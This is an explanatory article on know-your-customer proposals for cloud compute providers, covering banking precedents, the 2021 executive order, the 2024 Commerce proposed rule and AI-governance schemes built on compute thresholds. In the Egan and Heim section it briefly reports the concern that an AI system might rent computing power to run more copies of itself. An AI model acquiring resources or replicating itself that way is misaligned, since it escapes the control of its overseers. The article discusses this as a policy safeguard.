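# Know-your-customer proposals for cloud computing and the 2024 US Commerce Department proposed rule

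## What is a know-your-customer rule for cloud computing?

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud computing would require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers, much as banks must when they open accounts. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of January 2021 called for such a rule to counter foreign hackers who rent American servers. In 2023, AI policy researchers proposed one so that the government would know who was training the most powerful AI models. President Biden combined the two aims in an executive order that October. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, published a draft regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The department never finalized the draft, so it is not legally binding.

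### Renting a computer

The proposed rule concerns infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Suppose a three-person start-up wants to train a model that spots cracks in photographs of bridges. It needs eight AI chips for a week, and each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. So a founder opens an account on a cloud company's website, chooses a machine with eight chips, installs an operating system and the start-up's code, pays by the hour and deletes the machine at the end of the week. The cloud company owns and maintains the hardware, and the customer decides what to run on it.

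That freedom separates IaaS from the two other kinds of cloud service in the standard US definitions. Mell and Grance (2011) wrote these definitions for the National Institute of Standards and Technology in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*. A customer of a platform service uploads an application, and the provider manages the underlying servers and operating system. A customer of a software service uses the provider's finished program, such as web-based email. Only IaaS gives customers something close to a blank computer, which makes it useful to both hackers and AI developers.

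The boundary is less clear in the proposed rule. BIS kept the core of the definition, a service on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined", and included free trials. But it also read the definition to cover content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their visitors), proxy services and the systems that translate domain names into network addresses. Customers of a proxy service do not normally install an operating system on it, so this reading looks broader than the definition's wording. Companies had already disagreed about the scope in 2021, when some asked Commerce to exclude platform and software services and others wanted the broadest possible reading.

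Commerce also asked in 2021 what a customer has to show to open an account. Commenters replied that providers had no uniform practice but normally required an email address and a payment method. These let a provider bill the account but are poor evidence of who is using it. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) wrote that US cloud companies still had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before giving access to advanced AI computing.

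Egan and Heim point out that very large customers often sign contracts for a fixed total amount of computing, so the provider at least has a company's name. It may not know who owns or controls the company.

### The model from banking

Banks have faced both problems for decades. According to the Treasury Department, Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, signed in October 2001, directed it to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts. Each bank must have a written Customer Identification Program (CIP). *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), lists what a bank must normally obtain before opening an account: a name, an address, an identification number and, for individuals, a date of birth. Americans must give a taxpayer number, but foreigners can give a passport number instead.

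The bank then has a "reasonable time" after opening the account to verify what the customer told it. It can check a passport or a company's articles of incorporation, or compare the answers with a credit agency's records. The bank needs only a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. Its procedures must state what happens if it cannot form that belief, including when to refuse or close the account and what the customer may do with the account while the bank tries to verify their identity. BIS adopted the programme's name and the "reasonable belief" test for its cloud proposal.

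A shell company with valid papers can pass all of these checks. Since May 2018 banks have therefore also had to identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who own or control it. *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), from the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), defines these as everybody who owns at least 25 percent of the company, directly or through other companies, plus one person who runs it. Indirect holdings are added together. In FinCEN's example, Betty is a beneficial owner because she holds 20 percent of the customer through one company and 16⅔ percent through another, for a total of 36⅔ percent. Carl and Diane are not, because they hold only 16⅔ percent each.

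Five partners who each own a fifth of a firm would also fall below the ownership threshold, and the bank would have to learn only the name of whoever manages the firm. Under the eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, the bank may rely on the company's own account of its owners, without investigating, unless it knows of facts that call the account into question.

BIS used a slightly different definition for cloud customers, covering anyone who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. This is almost word for word the test that Egan and Heim quote from another Treasury scheme, under which companies had to report their owners directly to FinCEN. The choice could matter because a bank can stop after identifying one controlling person, while several people might have substantial control of the same firm.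 BIS asked the public how to define "substantial control."

The Treasury has since loosened both of its own regimes. A final rule of August 2026 permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to FinCEN, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Banks must still ask companies who owns them, but since February 2026 they have had to do so only when a company opens its first account, and again if doubts arise or their own risk procedures call for it. FinCEN proposed in November to write this change into the regulation, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

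Besides checking identity, a bank must watch how customers behave and file a suspicious activity report when something looks wrong. The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a report on transactions of at least $5,000 when the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction makes no sense for that customer and has no reasonable explanation. The bank ordinarily has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, and it may not tell the customer about the report.

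### Four duties under one name

People who argue about know-your-customer (KYC) rules for the cloud often have different duties in mind. Suppose a firm called Halden Analytics rents 5,000 AI chips from a cloud provider for three months. A duty to identify the customer requires the provider to record the name, address and perhaps owners that Halden gives. A duty to verify requires it to check those answers against a source Halden does not control, such as a company register. A duty to monitor applies after the account opens and requires the provider to check whether Halden is using the chips as it said it would and whether it has doubled its order. A duty to act requires the provider to report Halden to the government or refuse to serve it.

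A law can impose any of these without the rest. For example, the proposed rule would have required providers to collect basic details from every customer but verify only the foreign ones. Reporting and refusal also conflict. A provider can keep monitoring a customer it has reported if it continues to serve them, but closing the account ends that monitoring and may send the customer to a competitor abroad.

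The AI policy literature does not always distinguish between these duties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses KYC to cover all of them: identity checks, a statement of the intended AI project, logs of use, reports of suspicious activity and denial of access to unverified users above a threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) separates record keeping from verification, but its "verification" includes checking that the AI systems a customer builds match what the customer reported. That is monitoring in the terms used for Halden, and it requires much more of a cloud company than checking a passport.

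The difference matters for privacy, because finding out what Halden's chips are doing could reveal something about its work, while checking a company register would not. Egan and Heim think a provider can learn a good deal from what it already knows, such as the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and how the customer wants the chips connected, without looking at the customer's data or code. They concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to confirm, because training a model and running a finished one can both take intensive computing, and some services are designed so that the provider cannot see inside them.

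### Why AI policy cares about compute

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and researchers measure it by counting arithmetic operations. A training run is the process by which a model learns from data using that power. BIS defined the term with no minimum size, so the bridge-crack model counts as much as a leading laboratory's next release; any limit on which runs matter has to come from somewhere else in a rule. The size of a run follows from a simple product:

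operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of peak speed achieved

If 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second run for 90 days at 40 percent of that speed, they perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The compute provider, the company renting out the chips, knows their model, how many it supplied and, because it bills by the hour, for how long. It has to guess only the percentage of full speed at which they ran. It can therefore use its invoices to calculate a firm upper limit on the size of the run and make a fair estimate of the actual figure. This calculation is why, in practice, providers could apply a compute threshold without reading anything that belongs to the customer, as Egan and Heim claim. The calculation would fail if a customer split the work among several providers, since each would see only its own part.

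Large AI training runs need so many chips that few organisations can assemble them alone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from companies in this group. Much of the world's compute is also within reach of US law. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the compute added globally since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

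These figures somewhat overstate how much computing a KYC rule would cover. They measure who owns chips, and Google and Meta use many of theirs for their own models. A KYC rule would not apply to that use because there is no customer to identify. Egan and Heim noted this gap and suggested that a scheme might eventually cover in-house computing as well.

Egan and Heim also argue that working through the cloud gives more control. Once a chip has left the country, the US government cannot recall it or decide what its owner does with it, but a provider can limit or end remote access (the use of chips in a data centre over a network) at any time. However, cutting off a customer who has already trained and downloaded a model does not undo the training. This control also does not help against dangerous models that need little compute, which Egan and Heim leave to other safeguards.

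### How a US rule comes into force

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the government. The 2021 and 2023 orders directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations, but did not themselves require cloud companies to verify anyone's identity.

An agency that is unsure how to carry out such an instruction can begin with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which is mostly a list of questions. Commerce did so in September 2021 and received 21 comments. The agency next publishes a proposed rule with draft text, reasons and a cost estimate, and anyone may comment on it. The agency must consider the comments, and it may then revise the draft, drop it or take no further action. If it goes ahead, it publishes a final rule, answers the main objections and sets a date for compliance. BIS expected to give providers up to a year to comply.

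The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, also reviews significant rules before publication, once as a proposal and again in final form. It normally has up to 90 days for each review, circulates the draft to other agencies and can send it back. A rule can therefore stall without any public decision to abandon it.

The Commerce Department needs authority from a statute as well as an executive order, and the main statute here is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets a president who has declared a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president does not need new approval from Congress for each measure. IEEPA also sets penalties for violating the resulting regulations.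 The law firm DWT put the maximum civil penalty under the proposed rule at $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful offences.

IEEPA's powers concern foreign interests, which helps explain why Commerce planned to have cloud providers verify foreign customers and to impose few requirements on American ones. The act also exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value, as well as most trade in informational materials. Licensing everyone who trains a large model in the United States, including American companies, would require another law.

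### Timeline

- **19 January 2021:** President Trump signs Executive Order 13984, on identity checks for foreign cloud customers.
- **24 September 2021:** Commerce publishes its advance notice.
- **October 2023:** Egan and Heim propose KYC for providers of large-scale AI compute.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which adds reports on foreign customers' AI training.
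- **29 January 2024:** BIS publishes the proposed rule and takes comments until 29 April.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump, back in office, revokes Executive Order 14110 but not his own order of 2021.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS warns that renting out chips to train AI models for Chinese parties can require an export licence where the provider knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use.
- **November 2026:** Commerce has still issued no final rule.

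## Why did the US first plan identity checks on foreign cloud customers?

The US first planned the checks because of foreign hackers, not AI. President Trump described the problem in the preamble to the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which he signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The hackers rented American servers, then moved to new ones and destroyed the evidence before US officials could get information through legal process. Foreign resellers, who buy American cloud services and sell them on, made it easier for hackers to get servers and avoid detection.

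### How a rented server hides an attacker

The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), whose members include executives from Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, describes a typical case in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023). An attacker who wants to infect an American's computer rents a server to control the malware, registers a domain name and sets up a mail server to send an infected attachment. If the victim opens it, the attacker can use the rented server to steal files or lock them for ransom.

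Several companies each see part of an attack. The hosting company may have billing details and the network address the attacker logged in from, but that address may belong to a service that hides the attacker's location. The domain registrar has whatever contact details the attacker gave. The victim's internet provider may see that a gigabyte of data went to an unfamiliar server. Attackers can set up such a server within minutes or hours, dismantle it after use and start again with another provider.

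US agencies can compel any provider with a presence in the United States to hand over its records, though the process can take longer than the attack. When a foreign reseller has no US presence, investigators have to ask its government for help, which is often slow and, with some countries, unworkable. Law enforcement officials told NSTAC that criminals seek out certain resellers because those resellers require so little identification. Resellers account for a tiny percentage of cloud sales, and foreign ones for even less, but nobody gave the committee a figure for their share of the abuse.

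NSTAC notes that the FBI may prefer hackers to stay on American servers, where it can monitor and disrupt them, while the National Security Agency (NSA) may prefer them overseas, where it has authority to gather intelligence. A rule that drove hackers to foreign providers could therefore help the NSA but hinder the FBI.

### The incidents officials cited

The order doesn't mention any specific attacks, but in a statement issued the same day, O'Brien (2021), Trump's national security adviser, cited the break-ins at FireEye, a security company, and SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. He also claimed that abuse of American cloud services had "played a role in every cyber incident during the last four years."

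O'Brien offered no evidence for this, and "every" is hard to believe. Even if he was right about the two named cases, "played a role" doesn't specify how the hackers got access to the servers, which matters most for an identity rule. They might have rented servers openly as foreigners, posed as Americans or broken into somebody else's account, and a check on foreign customers directly addresses only the first of these. SolarWinds is also an awkward example because the attackers reached their victims through a tampered software update. An identity check could at most have made it harder for them to rent the servers they used afterwards.

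The evidence had not improved much by 2023. Officials who briefed NSTAC could not specify which kinds of abuse worried them most, which tactics they wanted to stop or where they had the most trouble. The committee concluded that nobody had properly documented the scale of the problem. One official admitted having no data on whether identity checks would be useful. The briefings established that foreign hackers use American servers, a much weaker claim than O'Brien's.

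### What the order required

Trump based the order on a national emergency that President Obama had declared in Executive Order 13694 of April 2015. Obama's order was about freezing the assets of people behind serious cyberattacks, and he reported it to Congress in the White House's *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Blocking the Property of Certain Persons* (2015). He took further steps under the same emergency in the White House's *Executive Order 13757* (2016), and Trump's order came next. This is why Trump's order and the later proposed rule share the title "Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency". A White House notice of March 2026 still lists the 2021 order among the measures taken under the emergency.

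Freezing assets works only if officials know whose assets to freeze. Section 1 of the 2021 order dealt with people they could not yet name. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations under which American IaaS providers would verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have to keep:

- the customer's name, address and national identification number;
- the means of payment, including any card number or cryptocurrency wallet address;
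- an email address and telephone number;
- the network addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access.

The access log is much more than a bank collects when someone opens an account. It may also be the most useful record for an investigator, because a customer who gives a false name still has to connect from somewhere.

Section 1 also let the Secretary exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of customer, after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. The Secretary could do so, for example, if the provider already followed good security practices that deterred abuse. The order did not list those practices, so the number of exempt companies would depend on what Commerce later accepted.

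Section 5 defined who counted as foreign. A "United States person" included citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A Brazilian student renting a server while living in Boston would therefore not be checked, but would be after moving home to São Paulo. An attacker in São Paulo would also be checked, unless they convinced the provider that they were in Boston. The definition of IaaS was also broad, covering both small virtual servers that share a machine with others and whole physical machines, whether or not the provider helped to run them.

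Section 2 created two special measures. The first let the Secretary prohibit or restrict accounts for people in a particular country if a significant number of people there were reselling American cloud services that hackers used. The second let the Secretary do the same to a particular foreign person or company that had a pattern of such reselling or of using the services for hacking directly. Under the first measure, the Secretary could stop even hospitals and universities in a country from renting American servers if enough resellers there served hackers.

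Before using either measure, the Secretary had to consider the harm to legitimate business, the cost to American providers and the effect on criminal investigations. For a country, the Secretary also had to consider whether it had a legal assistance treaty with the United States and how well the treaty worked. Finally, the Secretary had to wait until 180 days after Commerce issued final identity rules. Commerce has never issued them, so the special measures have never been available.

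### The 2021 consultation

President Biden revoked several of Trump's orders when he took office but kept this one, as Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that tracks security regulation, noted. Commerce missed the 18 July 2021 deadline for proposing regulations. It instead sent an advance notice to the White House, which, according to the blog, received it for review on 5 August and approved it on 13 September. Commerce published the notice on 24 September and gave the public a month to comment.

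The notice's questions, which Commerce drafted before its Bureau of Industry and Security took over the rule, already showed the main difficulty, which was identifying foreign customers. Commerce asked whether providers could verify foreigners without also verifying Americans, whether they knew who was using accounts held by resellers, and how they could tell which country a customer was in. It also asked whether to require reports of suspicious activity, and whether to combine a few fixed identity requirements with procedures that each provider would adapt to its own risks.

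Many of the 21 commenters wanted the record-keeping duties to cover a broad range of services, according to a later summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Some were mainly concerned with problems other than spying. The Motion Picture Association, for example, wanted help finding the operators of pirate websites, who it said almost always gave providers false identities. It asked Commerce to cover domain registrars, payment processors, advertising networks and cryptocurrency exchanges, and to apply the checks to American customers too, according to TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates*. It also wanted providers to close the accounts of customers who did not correct false details.

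The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* makes a more general case for regulation. A provider earns money from anonymous accounts, while much of the harm from crimes committed with them falls on other people, so the provider may check its customers less than society would want. The centre supported basic verification, repeated over the life of the account, but thought providers should choose their own methods. Because most customers obey the law, it wanted Commerce to collect only what investigators would need in most cases.

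The large cloud companies favoured checks that varied with risk. Friedman (2021) reported in *Cloud Service Providers Argue for ‘Risk-Based Approach’ To Prevent Abuse* that Microsoft and Google Cloud defended the security of their platforms and warned that regulation could do damage. BSA, a software industry group, doubted that the benefits would exceed the costs, because hackers skilled enough to attack from American servers, often with government backing, could also get past the checks. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the order's goal, but Voci (2021) wrote on its behalf that the order fell short of that goal, would hurt American providers in Europe and could disrupt talks with the European Union on data transfers.

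The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made the most detailed case against the plan. ITIF (2021) argued that unless Americans also had to prove their identity, a foreign hacker could avoid the check by claiming to be American. It added that few countries had widely available electronic identity systems, so staff would have to inspect scanned documents in many languages, and that the stored scans would attract thieves. Honest foreigners might go to a non-American provider, while criminals could use stolen cards, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that had already passed verification. ITIF wanted Biden to rescind the identity and special-measure provisions, and preferred section 3 of the order, on voluntary information sharing between companies and government.

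ITIF and the film studios wanted opposite outcomes, but both gave reasons to think that checking only foreigners would not work. BIS reported that commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers. BIS still proposed to verify only foreign ones, so it needed a way to tell them apart from Americans.

### The advisory committee's objections

In December 2022 the White House asked the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) what companies were doing voluntarily about foreign abuse of American infrastructure. The committee found no quick and accurate way to tell foreign abusers from domestic ones during routine online sales. It also concluded that the identity checks in the 2021 order "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse. The state-backed hackers who most concerned investigators were also the most likely to pass as Americans, using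 American addresses and phone numbers, or to break into existing accounts. Others could move to uncooperative providers abroad. Checks aimed at foreigners would give abusers more reason to pose as Americans and could enlarge the market for stolen identities.

Some people who briefed NSTAC also expected the rule to help Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, particularly in emerging markets where customers worried less about Chinese data collection. Others thought Europeans would see the rule as a new American surveillance programme. People living under authoritarian governments might avoid American services for fear that their own security agencies would obtain their details.

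The committee had reasons to lean this way. According to the minutes in NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023), executives from Amazon and Broadcom led the study and a Microsoft executive chaired the full committee, so companies that the rule would regulate had a large part in judging it. The White House had also told the committee to preserve a voluntary model run by the private sector. The committee based its predictions about evasion on briefers' opinions, without a study to support them. Hock Tan of Broadcom, one of the co-chairs, stated the conclusion more cautiously, telling members that such checks "alone" were unlikely to reduce abuse.

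NSTAC describes several good practices for checking customers that it says raise attackers' costs. Some providers refuse an account when the customer's postal address, phone number and network address point to different places. Others give new customers only a little computing power until they have earned some trust, or use machine learning to score accounts for signs of fraud. NSTAC objected to collecting a fixed set of documents from every foreigner, from which a provider would learn little about how the customer behaved later.

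The committee was also wary of copying the suspicious activity reports that banks file. Banks can see what a transaction contains, but cloud providers generally cannot see what customers do on their servers, and nobody had told the committee what would count as suspicious enough to report. It recommended that government and industry agree on best practices before Commerce imposed any data-collection requirements. Commerce could then use those practices to decide which providers to exempt. The members approved the report unanimously on 26 September 2023.

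### Five months at the White House

By then Commerce had already sent its draft rule to the White House. In July 2023 the Biden administration had included the rule in its plan for carrying out the National Cybersecurity Strategy, with exemptions for providers that took a suitable risk-based approach, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, an online policy database. The blog Chemical Facility Security News reported on 17 August 2023 that the draft had reached the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs the day before. A later post gives the year as 2024, but this must be a mistake, because it also says the office approved the draft on 19 January 2024.

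The review took 156 days, against a normal limit of 90. The government's autumn 2023 regulatory agenda still described the draft as carrying out only the 2021 order. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, 75 days into the review, so Commerce must have added at least the provisions based on that order while the draft was at the White House.

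## What did AI policy researchers propose for compute providers?

AI policy researchers proposed that compute providers verify the few customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced AI models, and report high-risk customers to the government. Americans would face the same checks as foreigners. President Trump's 2021 order, by contrast, covered every foreign customer, even one renting a single small server, and exempted Americans. The main proposals appeared in 2023, while the Commerce Department was drafting a rule under Trump's order.

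### The first proposals

In early 2023 the British government published a review of the country's computing needs. Whittlestone, Avin and three colleagues replied in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* that the reviewers had acknowledged the risks of large-scale AI but had recommended nothing practical to address them. They suggested several remedies, including KYC. Two of the five worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, and one at OpenAI.

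The researchers' KYC proposal takes up a single paragraph. Companies supplying "very large amounts of compute" for AI would have to know their customers, perhaps by checking them against blacklists or investigating whether the computing might aid human rights abuses. The researchers expected this to affect only "a handful of customers". They did not set a threshold for "very large" or explain what a provider should do about a customer who failed the check.

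In the United States, the idea came up in a debate about China's access to advanced AI chips. The government had restricted sales of these chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them through the cloud. In May and June 2023, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a two-part analysis of how officials could respond.

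CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* considered, in its first part, blocking everyone in China from renting the restricted chips, and advised against it. In the second part, CSET looked more favourably on blocking only military, security and intelligence users. Both plans were weak because the available legal power applied only to Americans who knew that they were helping a forbidden customer, and nobody required cloud companies to find out who their customers were. A provider could therefore lower its legal risk by not asking. CSET concluded that either control would probably be ineffective without something like a KYC duty.

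CSET doubted that KYC would be enough, because a provider could correctly identify a customer and still not know whether to serve it. China's government encourages civilian companies to share technology with the military, so CSET thought it nearly impossible to be confident that any Chinese company was purely commercial.

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published on 25 May 2023, called for government licences both for developing highly capable models and for running the data centres that host them. It borrowed KYC from banking and gave it two meanings. Developers would have to "know the cloud", which meant using only licensed data centres. In some sensitive cases, data centre operators would also have to know who was using the models they hosted. Microsoft suggested that operators might report to a regulator any use of compute that looked like a large training run, but it left most of the details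 for later.

Microsoft stood to benefit from this plan, since it already had the security staff and data centres that a licence would require, and smaller competitors might not. But it also proposed that developers could qualify to run their own infrastructure. The plan was much narrower than the checks on all foreign customers that Commerce had asked about in 2021, when Microsoft warned that regulation could do damage.

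### Egan and Heim's scheme

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim turned these suggestions into a detailed scheme in October 2023. Egan was a master's student at Harvard, on leave from a post in the Australian prime minister's department. Heim led GovAI's work on compute and had signed the British statement.

The researchers were worried about two risks. The first was that foreign armed forces, or governments that abuse human rights, would rent the chips they could no longer buy. The second was that new models would have dangerous abilities, wherever their developers lived. A model might help a novice design a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks by itself or cause harm in ways that nobody had predicted. The scheme includes American customers because of this second risk. In a footnote, the researchers add that an AI system might try to rent computing power, for example to run more copies of itself.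 Requiring every large customer to be a real legal entity would make that harder.

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned the remote use of restricted chips by people in China. Egan and Heim opposed such a ban. They argued that a few advanced chips make little difference to China's abilities, but a buyer can combine many small shipments into one powerful cluster. A renter cannot stockpile chips, and the provider can still cut off the renter's access. They argued that a complete ban would give up this advantage and push Chinese customers towards domestic or other foreign suppliers.

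They therefore recommended blocking only customers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology, and only above the compute threshold. Other Chinese companies could keep renting as much compute as they liked if they passed the checks. Tim Fist of CNAS, who had worked on the two-part cloud analysis, told Inside AI Policy (2023) that some people in Washington instead wanted to stop all exports to China in the AI supply chain, including chips and cloud services. CNAS preferred a "surgical" approach with thresholds.

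#### A threshold that moves

Egan and Heim suggested defining the threshold as a total number of operations, starting at roughly the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. Since GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, they reasoned that any customer over the threshold could afford the paperwork.

Government and industry would then review the threshold regularly. If better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, officials would lower it. If society became better at coping with such models, they could raise it. Under the proposal, officials would consider both because a count of operations measures computing effort, which is only an indirect measure of danger.

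Microsoft had made the same criticism of compute thresholds and hoped to replace them with a test of what a model could do. Such a test would track the danger more closely, but it is hard to see how a cloud company could apply it to a model its customer has not trained yet. The company can, however, count chip-hours from the first day.

#### A customer crosses the threshold

Egan and Heim did not put a number on their threshold in October. By December they supported the figure of 10²⁶ operations that President Biden had used in Executive Order 14110, so this example uses it too. Suppose Halden Analytics, the imaginary firm introduced earlier, rents 5,000 chips for 90 days. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed:

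5,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 16 percent of the threshold, so Halden does not have to go through the checks. It then replaces its order with one for 45,000 chips, which use up another 1.6 percent of the threshold every day. The paper suggests warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent. Halden would reach these on days 23 and 42 of the new order, and the threshold on day 55. If it had not passed the checks by then, the provider would have to cut off its access.

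To pass, Halden would have to supply:

- its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and articles of association;
- the names of its directors, senior managers and board members;
- the full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of its key staff and every beneficial owner;
- a broad description of what it wants the compute for, and details of anyone it sublets to.

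The provider would check the answers against government registers. It would then watch for orders larger than Halden's stated project would need, or for usage that looks like training when Halden had claimed to be running a finished model.

In practice the provider would probably start earlier than day 23. Customers usually have to negotiate with a sales team to rent tens of thousands of connected chips. Egan and Heim expected most customers either to plan a run above the threshold from the start or never to come close, so the warnings are for the rare customer whose use gradually grows to that level.

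The example also exposes gaps in the proposal. A provider that assumed the chips were running at full speed, as it must to get a firm upper limit, would count Halden as crossing the threshold on day 16, not day 55. The proposal does not specify which figure counts. It also sets no period over which usage adds up, so a company that only ran a popular chatbot on rented chips would eventually cross any fixed total. It does include the caveat that failed attempts and experiments can bring a developer's total to between two and four times what the final training run uses, so Halden might cross the threshold without training any single model that large. These errors would matter much more if crossing the threshold meant a ban rather than an identity check.

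#### Which customers the provider would report

Passing the identity check would not necessarily keep Halden out of the government's files. Officials would define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report customers who matched them. Egan and Heim suggest several warning signs, including:

- a place on the Entity List or a sanctions list;
- owners, board members or managers with strong ties to a country of concern;
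- connections from such a country, or large flows of data to or from it;
- funding from an unclear source;
- an order for much more compute than the leading models normally need.

Some of these would catch many innocent firms. One possible sign of foreign ties is a director or senior manager with a current position at a research institution in a country of concern, which could apply to a start-up whose co-founder still teaches in Beijing. The last sign would flag every record-breaking training run, including those of well-known American laboratories. That was probably deliberate, since the scheme was also meant to give the government early warning of sudden advances in AI.

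A report would let officials learn who was renting large amounts of compute before deciding whether to restrict anyone else. It would not automatically end the reported customer's access. The government could also attach other rules to the check. For example, if it required AI developers to follow safety practices, a provider could ask a customer to confirm that it followed them.

#### What the government would have to build

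Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to write the rules with industry, update the threshold and punish violations. It would draw on BIS's knowledge of export controls and on FinCEN's experience with banks. They also suggested spot checks on customers, rewards for whistleblowers and, if the threat grew, investigators who would search the dark web for people secretly reselling compute.

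The researchers emphasized enforcement because of what had happened in banking. US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act for more than a decade, and few banks complied. In 1985 the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reports rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive. The researchers concluded that the new unit should be willing to impose substantial fines from the start, although it would often know less about cloud computing than the companies it supervised.

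Egan and Heim proposed using Trump's 2021 order as the legal authority for the scheme, with light checks for ordinary customers and full checks for those above the threshold. They thought the president would probably need to issue a new order to cover companies that train models on their own chips.

Finally, the researchers wanted other countries to adopt the same checks, starting with those that have many data centres, such as Japan and countries in Europe. An international body could share information about risky customers and set common standards, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused, but they preferred persuasion. They acknowledged that if the United States acted alone for long, customers who valued privacy would move to less regulated countries.

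### Metering customers and cutting them off

In late 2023, BIS asked the public how export controls should treat rented chips. Heim and Egan (2023) responded with *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, which made the same case for measuring customers' compute use and cutting off their access. They estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would require renting 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, at a cost of at least $350 million, an order that no provider was likely to overlook.

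Because access could be stopped quickly, they recommended waiting before widening the restrictions. American laboratories would probably build the next generation of models first, and Biden's order required them to give the government their safety test results. Officials would thus learn about a new danger before Chinese customers could create it on rented chips, and could widen the restrictions then.

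The plan depends on American companies staying ahead and on their tests detecting the danger before a Chinese customer finishes training and downloads its model.

Heim and Egan also proposed that providers tell Commerce every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region of the world, including to customers far below the threshold. Their first paper had not included this duty. A sudden rise in small Chinese orders might mean that developers were splitting up a large training run, or that they were sending minor jobs to American clouds to free their own chips for training. Regional totals would reveal either pattern without naming customers, but officials could not tell from them which was happening.

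### Four roles for a provider

In March 2024, Heim, Egan, Fist and five co-authors described a much larger job for cloud companies in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They compared providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to some people on the government's behalf. They gave compute providers four roles:

| Role | What the provider would do | Example |
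|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect customers' models and data | Stop a hacker from stealing a trained model |
| Record keeper | Keep basic records of who used how much compute | Help investigators trace a harmful model to its developer |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and whether their activity matches what they reported | Confirm that a customer is training several small models and not one large one |
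| Enforcer | Limit or end a customer's access | Withhold compute until a developer proves it has notified the government of a large run |

As a securer, the provider also protects its customers from theft. The earlier scheme had no such role, and the provider's main task was to protect the public from its customers. According to the paper, large providers' existing security would stop most opportunistic attackers but not hackers with a government's resources.

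The verifier role would bring the biggest change for American developers. Biden's order required them to report their own large training runs but gave the government no way to check the reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers identify domestic customers above the threshold and compare what those customers reported to the government with the compute they used. To limit the effect on privacy, a provider could report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

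The researchers also found that the law gave no basis for most of the enforcement role they proposed for compute providers. The proposed rule would have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict foreign customers linked to hacking. But it gave no one explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later become dangerous, and it did not cover American developers. Congress would have to pass a new law to fill these gaps.

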